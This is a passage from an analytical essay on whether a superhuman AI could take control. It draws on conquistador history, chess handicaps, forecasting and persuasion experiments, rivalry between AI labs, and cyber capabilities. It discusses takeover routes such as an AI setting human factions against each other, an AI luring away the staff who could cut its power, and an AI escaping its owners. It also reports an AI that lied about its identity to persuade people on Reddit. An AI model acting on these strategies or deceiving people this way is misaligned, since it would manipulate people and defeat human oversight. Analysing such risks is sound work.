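Kokotajlo has written an essay about three cases in which small forces overcame far larger ones. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. All three succeeded within a few decades in the early sixteenth century.

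Cortés set out in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to the Macmillan history textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Pizarro had only a few hundred men when he ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who felt safe because he had an army of about 40,000 nearby. Both conquerors knew little about the places they were invading and also had to fight other Spaniards.

Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish and Portuguese conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, though not overwhelmingly better, and that they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. The conquistadors had experience of such conquests, while their victims had never faced anything similar. He thinks that if a modest advantage was enough for the conquistadors, an AI might take over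 much of the world without godlike technology or more power than everyone else combined.

Historians give more weight to the circumstances. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the conquerors' boldness, guns and horses, and divisions within both empires as causes of the conquests. The Spanish gained local allies at each stage, and most of the soldiers on Cortés's side were Indigenous people with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits the epidemic as much as military resources and strategy for Cortés's capture of the city.

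Barnett argued for the importance of disease in an exchange with Kokotajlo. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. He argued that the main difference was Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had formed his most important alliance before smallpox arrived, and that Afonso had no help from disease. He added that even if an epidemic had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, the Spanish would still have been far weaker on paper. Barnett thought this understated the damage, because a state that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command and its ability to organise a defence.

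People also disagree about how large the technological gap was. Some military historians think horses, steel and disciplined formations gave the Spanish an enormous advantage, which would make their victories weaker evidence of what a modest advantage can do. The Portuguese had ships that hardly anyone in the Indian Ocean could beat, and they took ports they could supply by sea, not inland empires. Cortés arrived with horses and cannon, whereas an AI, like Bensinger's fast scientists, would have to get its weapons built first.

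The conquerors had another advantage that an AI might lack. Nobody in Mexico or Peru could attack Spain, so if an expedition failed, the Spanish lost only that expedition. If an AI depended on data centres, its opponents could attack them. As titotal observes, it is hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm". The AI would first need to find a safe place to operate, as Karnofsky expects it to.

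Even so, Cortés and Pizarro show how a small force can use resources that belong to others. Cortés didn't need as many Spaniards as there were Aztecs, because he could persuade the Aztecs' enemies to fight beside him. In terms of Lanchester's equations, he increased the size of his force instead of relying on his soldiers' effectiveness. This supports Kokotajlo's view that an AI might gain power by advising one human faction against another. But Cortés found allies partly because many people already hated Aztec rule, so his success also suggests that a society is safer when fewer of its members would welcome an outsider's help.

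Japan's experience in the 1850s, which Kokotajlo also discusses, shows how a weaker side can keep its independence. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government before the American commander Matthew Perry arrived with warships to force the country to open to trade. Japan's ruler stayed away from the negotiations, so Perry had no chance to seize him as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa. Over the following decades, Japan modernised its economy and army. The United States was less set on conquest than Spain had been, which may explain much of the difference in outcome. But Japan had also studied events abroad, and it had time to learn from the stronger side. Inca forces also got better at fighting cavalry with practice, but by then they had lost most of their empire.

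### What carries over from chess

The chess results are good evidence that better play can overcome a large disadvantage, but when Leela starts without a rook or a queen, it can win only if its opponent makes serious mistakes. People also make many mistakes in wars, markets and elections, but an AI would find those mistakes harder to predict than mistakes in chess.

People also need some skill to use their extra resources. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight in chess is worth about 600 rating points when he plays his students but only about 50 among average eight-year-olds, who lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters. Governments facing an unfamiliar kind of opponent might be more like the children than like strong players. They could have enough power stations and armies to win and still use them too late or against the wrong target.

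Like ordinary chess, handicap games leave out hidden plans and changes to the rules. They also have no equivalent of officials or soldiers defecting, since captured pieces never join the other side. Trading pieces does have a real-world counterpart, because people might protect themselves by disconnecting important systems and refusing complicated deals with an AI they didn't trust.

Experiments with other games could help answer the question. Go would allow finer measurements than chess, because the weaker player can start with any number of extra stones. StarCraft, a strategy game in which both sides act at once and see only part of the map, would show how much speed and secrecy add to the stronger player's advantage. A game with alliances, such as Diplomacy, would test whether a player who starts with few armies can win by persuading others to help. If the break-even handicap grew sharply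 as games became more open-ended, that would strengthen the case that greater skill gives a decisive advantage. If it levelled off, people's resources would look like better protection.

Cybersecurity exercises would be closer to the conflicts that matter. Researchers could set a capable AI against human defenders, and vary the number of defenders, the time they had to respond and whether a weaker AI helped them. They should train the attacking AI for the unequal contest, to avoid repeating the mistake with Stockfish. They should also report each team's first attempt separately from its later ones, because a team that wins only after several defeats, as Xiong did, might not survive a conflict it could fight only once.

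## What happens where AI matches or beats the best people

Besides chess, researchers have compared AI with the best people at forecasting events and persuading people, two skills that politicians, generals and investors depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor chose the same skills to test their view that capability can achieve little by itself. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats both predictions.

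If they are right, even a system better than people at everything would be only slightly better at these two skills, and would gain little power from them. Otherwise, it might foresee a crisis long before any government, or talk officials into giving up their authority.

### How much better than people a forecaster could be

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Chess turned out to have a lot of it. A task can have little headroom because people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because nobody could do it well, however clever they were. Narayanan and Kapoor put forecasting in the second group. They think the randomness of events gives it a high "irreducible error", and that trained people are already close to that limit.

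The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability *q* to what actually happened scores 2(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know beforehand. A perfect forecaster says 70% and averages 0.42 over many such questions, while someone who says 60% averages 0.44. Even the best possible machine could therefore improve on the second forecaster by only 0.02 on average.

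Chaos is one reason why some events stay unpredictable. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, as Heninger and Johnson explain in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). Suppose a measurement is off by a small amount *ε*, and the error doubles every *d* days. A forecast based on that measurement becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*, which happens after *T* days:

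*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*ε*)

If a forecast's error doubles daily and the forecast can tolerate a thousandfold increase, the forecast stays useful for about 10 days. Weather simulations beat historical averages for roughly that long. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add only 10 days, and a million times as precise only 20. Quantum physics also rules out perfect measurement. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which might make people harder to manipulate.

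But even where a limit exists, people may be far from it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2016 preprint, makes this point using the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In an early study, Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, which suggested the task was impossible. He later ran tournaments with shorter-term questions and found a small group of "superforecasters" who beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. The superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. So experienced professionals can fall well short of what is possible, at least for events within the next year.

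A system could also do well in an unpredictable situation without predicting it. A skilled pinball player can keep the ball where her flippers will reach it without knowing where it will be a minute from now.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to the idea that people have nearly reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. He argued that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nothing rewarded getting the best possible Brier score (a measure of forecasting accuracy), so it would be a strange coincidence if people had come close to that score. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that skill at forecasting, like other human abilities, comes from tools and training, not biology. They also think that huge amounts of computation add little to a forecast, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get nearly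 all the accuracy possible.

This explains how people could be near the limit without it being a coincidence, but it doesn't show that they are. Nobody knows the true probability of a coup or an election result, so nobody can measure the limit directly. The best available test is whether AI forecasters overtake the best people, and by how much.

### Forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of 0 would mean that the two teams were equally accurate:

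| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in mid-2025 was far too large to be luck, but the latest one is tiny. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for it, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time.

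That doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, Metaculus calculated that the data were consistent with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

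People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By late August, a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the result, but a year earlier he had argued that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

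The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate comparison called ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These questions often need judgement about one-off events, whereas many of the other ForecastBench questions reward looking up data, which suits machines.

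Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares the newest AI systems with forecasts people made in July 2024. The comparison uses a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Those people also rarely updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. The Institute acknowledges that its human forecasts are old and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

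Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mainly copy the betting markets. An earlier analysis by the Institute found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the market prices it had seen. A system that repeats the market price will be about as accurate as the crowd, but it can't detect when the crowd is wrong. An AI system that the Financial Times tested on US interest-rate decisions did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain that rates would fall, the market put the chance in the low 90s, and the AI had at one point put it below 90%. Rates did fall, but one decision is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

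Metaculus's professionals make new forecasts every season, so its contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts, and they also had a near-tie. Good Judgment cited those contests in its own favour, saying that the professionals had always led "by a large margin", which was a fair description of 2025 but not of 2026.

Even a confirmed tie would not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI should stop at about the level of trained people if they are close to the limit, but it should also match them at some point if it is on its way past them. The bot team gained nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and only one more by the summer, which might be the start of a plateau or normal variation between seasons. Alexander called this a "great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) and expected a decisive answer within two years. If AI forecasters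 went far beyond the best people, he would expect the same with other skills, such as persuasion and research.

### What a good forecast is worth

An AI system that is only as accurate as the best people can still have an advantage because it is faster and cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and was 7%. A second system's forecast was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for a question like this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

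Speed also helps a forecaster make money. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, while a person might need hours to study one. This is a case of carry-over, since each win paid for larger bets. But the founder did not expect to multiply his money like that again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. An AI that kept winning would have to move to bigger markets, where it would face richer and better-informed opponents.

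In politics, a forecast matters only if it changes what someone does. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. People in his own movement were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he admits the numbers worried him, but he kept hoping because he thought the question was too unusual for the systems to judge well. He may be right. Still, he had just written an essay about how good these forecasters were, and he rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. Governments with more at stake might also reject forecasts that challenge theirs.

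### Persuasion in experiments

AI has gone further in persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved it.

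| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours, and they had good reason to try hard because they could win prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

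Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was not clearly better than before and still 4.1 points less than the AI.

The coached debaters caught up with the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about the same length as theirs, at about the same speed. Without that limit, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when their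 partner had made things up.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more rather than by understanding people better. That advantage is limited by how fast people read. Most people need a little over a minute to read 294 words, so most of a text ten times as long would go unread. An AI that spoke would also be limited by the time it takes to say the words. But these experiments don't rule out that a future system could find better ways to persuade people than giving them more facts.

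The effects had also mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Someone who wanted to change opinions permanently would probably have to keep talking to people.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1, and neither kind of conversation detectably affected how much they donated.

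### Persuading people against their own interests

None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests. Most of the participants only had to change their minds about a policy, and giving away a few pence of a bonus is a very small sacrifice. A real test would involve trying to persuade people to risk something that mattered to them, such as their savings or their job, which researchers can't ethically do.

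The prediction could also be right without offering much protection. Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to show that it would benefit them. He compares a persuader to a dealer in shares, who makes money by arranging trades that leave both buyer and seller better off. An AI that was very good at finding such trades could get people to do a great deal for it using only true statements. For example, it might offer each employee of a power company a better job elsewhere. Those who accepted would be better off, but the company might no longer have anyone who could cut off the AI's electricity.

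### Whether winning the conversation changes politics

The people in these experiments had agreed to sit down and talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They recruited 3,160 people, who spent four weeks getting to know a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

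The researchers then worked out how people would have voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, and a single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason is that the covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but by the end 40% still had not.

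Lack of opportunity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who did hear the chatbot's arguments, the effect was less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People who heard the arguments more often were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets seems to be much less persuasive than a proper argument. The chatbot could have argued harder, but its users were already slightly more likely than users of the normal version to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

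Many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, the issue in the experiment, so a covert campaign about abortion would probably achieve even less. But the experiment may understate what a company could do, because the participants knew they were in a study and the chatbot was only given instructions, while a company could train its chatbot to be more persuasive. The estimated effect of 1 point on the vote could decide a very close election, but the true effect could be zero or more than 3 points.

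Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no effects outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but they lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. A few campaigns used chatbots to text with voters, and one reported that only 1.7% of the people it contacted replied. Foreign governments did no better in the first five influence operations that OpenAI reported. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

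The election result is weak evidence, because the Republicans might have lost by even more without the advertisements, and because advertisements are not conversations. The reply rate is more informative. If everyone who answered the campaign's chatbot changed their opinion by 12.9 points, as people did in the experiments, the average change across everyone the campaign contacted would be about 0.2 points. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the number of people who replied would raise this to about 0.4 points.

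AI may still give campaigns an ordinary commercial advantage. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI, instead of 10,000. A rival could remove that advantage by buying the same technology.

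### Getting people to listen

Simon thinks persuading people is the easy part, and that the difficulty of getting their attention will hold AI back for the foreseeable future. One reply is that it is too early to tell, because only a few campaigns have tried chatbots and people still seldom discuss politics with them. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Velez and colleagues accept that the opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots in more of their daily lives.

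Another reply is that AI could also learn to win attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion broadly enough to include attracting attention, building relationships and deceiving people. Linch thinks today's systems are somewhere between an average person and an average professional by that standard. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that they could soon be far better than anyone. An AI might also not need to ask for attention. Systems that choose what people see on social media can promote an opinion without arguing for it, and Tadepalli's search deliberately left them out.

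One unauthorised experiment suggests that AI can already be persuasive outside the laboratory when people are willing to listen. Researchers in Zurich secretly used a 2024 model to post comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, it was more successful than about 98% of the forum's users. It also lied, posing in different comments as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. But the people it replied to had asked for opposing arguments, so it didn't have to persuade them to pay attention.

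The argument that a superior AI would control what happens assumes that contests of skill decide the outcomes that matter. AI has been beating people at persuasion, but there is very little sign that this has affected outcomes, because an AI has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. Forecasters face a similar obstacle, since decision-makers have to trust a forecast before it can make a difference. This is good evidence that a system can be better than the best people at an important skill and still have little power.

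It is weaker evidence about a system that is better than people at everything, which would also be better at attracting attention and earning trust. Even that system would face some obstacles. People have limited time, their opinions drift back after they are persuaded, and rivals could use persuasive systems of their own. But these obstacles matter most to someone trying to win over millions of voters. A minister who reads an AI's briefing every morning is already paying attention, and so is an engineer who asks an AI whether a new model is safe to release. An AI that wanted to influence either of them would have a willing listener and plenty of time, much like the AI in Hackenburg's experiments. Election results can't show how often such people accept bad advice, and none of these experiments measured it.

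## One leader or many rivals

A minister who doubts her AI's advice could ask a second AI to check it, much as Lee suggests using other AI systems against a rogue one. An AI better than every person might still have rivals that are nearly as good, but if it were far ahead of them, they could do little to check or counter it. So the argument that a superior AI would control what happens depends partly on its lead over the next best system, in time or capability.

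### How large a lead would have to be

Some politicians and AI executives want the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, partly because they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that building AGI first would give the winner that advantage.

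In one argument, AI progress is pictured as a series of numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that a system at some level, say 30, could overpower anyone with weaker AI, even at level 29. But perhaps no single step makes that much difference. A level-30 system might easily defeat people who had only today's AI and still have little advantage over a level-29 system. Its owner might dominate only if everyone else were still at level 15.

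This is a useful objection to thought experiments that put a superintelligence in today's world, where nobody else has AI nearly as good.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a large lead would be hard to get. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, partly because followers can train their models on answers from the leader's model (distillation). Spies can also steal the leader's model. AI companies reach about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, and stopping a determined attack by a well-funded state takes level 5. A country that feared defeat could also sabotage the leader's data centres. And a war might depend on which side had more drones, and building drones takes factories.

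They accept that AI might improve companies' security, and that AI systems doing AI research could quickly open a large gap. But they argue that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of AI, so no country would end up with the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't weaken the argument about superior AI, because a system that escaped its owners while it was far ahead would keep its lead.

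A smaller prize also changes the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. After they lower the prize for winning, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 points whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 point for racing and none for holding back. A country can therefore safely hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same, so they recommend international agreements and perhaps deterrence.

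### Whether leads grow or shrink

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a fairly short lead could be enough for such an advantage, even if many projects were improving at once. By a soft takeoff he meant progress like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would then be able to take over the world.

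He started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as 30 years did then, and if it were 100 times as fast, about four months would be enough. The 30-year figure is a guess, and an army sent back in time would soon run out of spare parts, which nobody would be making yet. But the lead a country needs plausibly gets shorter as technology changes faster.

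Kokotajlo then explained how one project could get so far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas in total. Having more ideas helps it discover new ones faster, so its lead grows. Spies and leaks would reduce the lead, but perhaps not quickly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.

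He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project is three years ahead of a rival that gains 100 ideas a year, so the project has 300 ideas the rival lacks. If research speeds up and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the rival can make up those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas.

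Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars speeding up on a ramp to a motorway. If both accelerate in the same way, a car that starts three seconds behind stays three seconds behind, even though the distance between them grows. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use, so a project could keep its lead in time only if it made a large share of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30% of the important research would probably be enough for a company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, but these don't measure each company's share of the field's progress.

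AI could also make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would know enough to leak them if AI systems did most of the research. Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter that spying might not speed up as much as research. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the effect he had overlooked, but he still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier technological revolutions.

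Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano found it plausible that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company that could take over the US government, for example with AI-assisted lobbying, would not need to fight it.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers a more peaceful route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that grew to produce nearly all the world's output could dominate other countries without attacking anyone or breaking international rules.

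This can't happen while countries all grow at the same steady rate, because an economy that starts out eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks AI could change the pattern. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with a formula in which *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant:

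*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts with an output of 60 and grows at 6% a year, while another starts with 40 and grows at 4%:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
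| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output within seventeen years, so it could hold only for a while. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to avoid this. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (American output is now about a third of everyone else's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of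 world output.

Cutting off trade would hurt a country's economy at first, since no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself. Davidson thinks a government might accept the damage if its economy were growing fast enough to recover within months. He thinks copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries such as Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere, and they could copy AI and robots too. American companies would also have good reason to sell their AI abroad. If an American AI taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and risk losing the customers to Chinese companies.

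Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it tried hard to stop them from copying its technology. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their present limits on exports of AI chips. But these countries would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later cut off the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to cut off the 49, unless they shared an ideology or could make binding promises.

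A single company would find it harder still. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. It would have to double its stock about nine times to overtake everyone else. If its robots could double the stock every month, the monopoly would have to last about nine months. If each doubling took a year, which is closer to the pace Davidson expected soon after AGI, the monopoly would have to last about nine years. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible, because AI systems might first greatly improve their own software.

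A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be very hard to catch. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of the world economy could claim much more than 60% of the unclaimed resources.

### How close the rivals are

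For both Kokotajlo and Davidson, a great deal depends on how quickly others can catch up with the leader. There is some evidence from today's AI, where the leading American companies are close together. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best models that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released between February and April 2026 scored about 159, 157 and 156. The margins of error were larger than these differences.

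Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that they lagged the leaders by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months by a stricter test of catching up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the gap on 3 December. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that one of Anthropic's models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute had estimated four to seven months in August.

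The true gaps are probably somewhat larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, and the leading companies have better models that they have not released.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They wrote that the public faces no immediate threat, and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers do not have the same weaknesses. They also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

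Secrecy evidently did not keep either company's discovery exclusive, because the other company made one too. But the companies have not published the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether one was a week or several months ahead. Both also reported to the same government, so that government may have had a lead over other countries even if neither company was far ahead of the other.

The value of a lead also depends on how long defences take to put in place. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. If a hostile country were six months behind them and most organisations needed a year to switch, that country would have six months to exploit the weaknesses.

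### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. The model was unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix important software before attackers had a similar model. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in turning a known flaw into a working attack, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later the same month, was two to three months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview therefore led GPT-5.5 by perhaps four or five months of ordinary progress. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also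 calls the model a step up, in a field where AI was already improving quickly.

The evidence about finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But organisations were also spending much more looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a widely used program that experts had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

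Anthropic and its partners did not expect the head start to last. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that defenders had only a "limited window" to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would at first let only trusted testers use Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

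Security fixes can even help attackers who are behind. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had been given fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A head start therefore protects people only if they receive the fixes quickly.

People at Anthropic chose to share their lead. An AI acting for itself would have little reason to warn the owners of software it meant to attack, and a government might keep the flaws secret to use them for spying. Anthropic's lead did not give the company control over its rivals or any government, but it never tried to use the model to gain such control, so nobody knows how much it could have gained.

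### Having an advantage and using it

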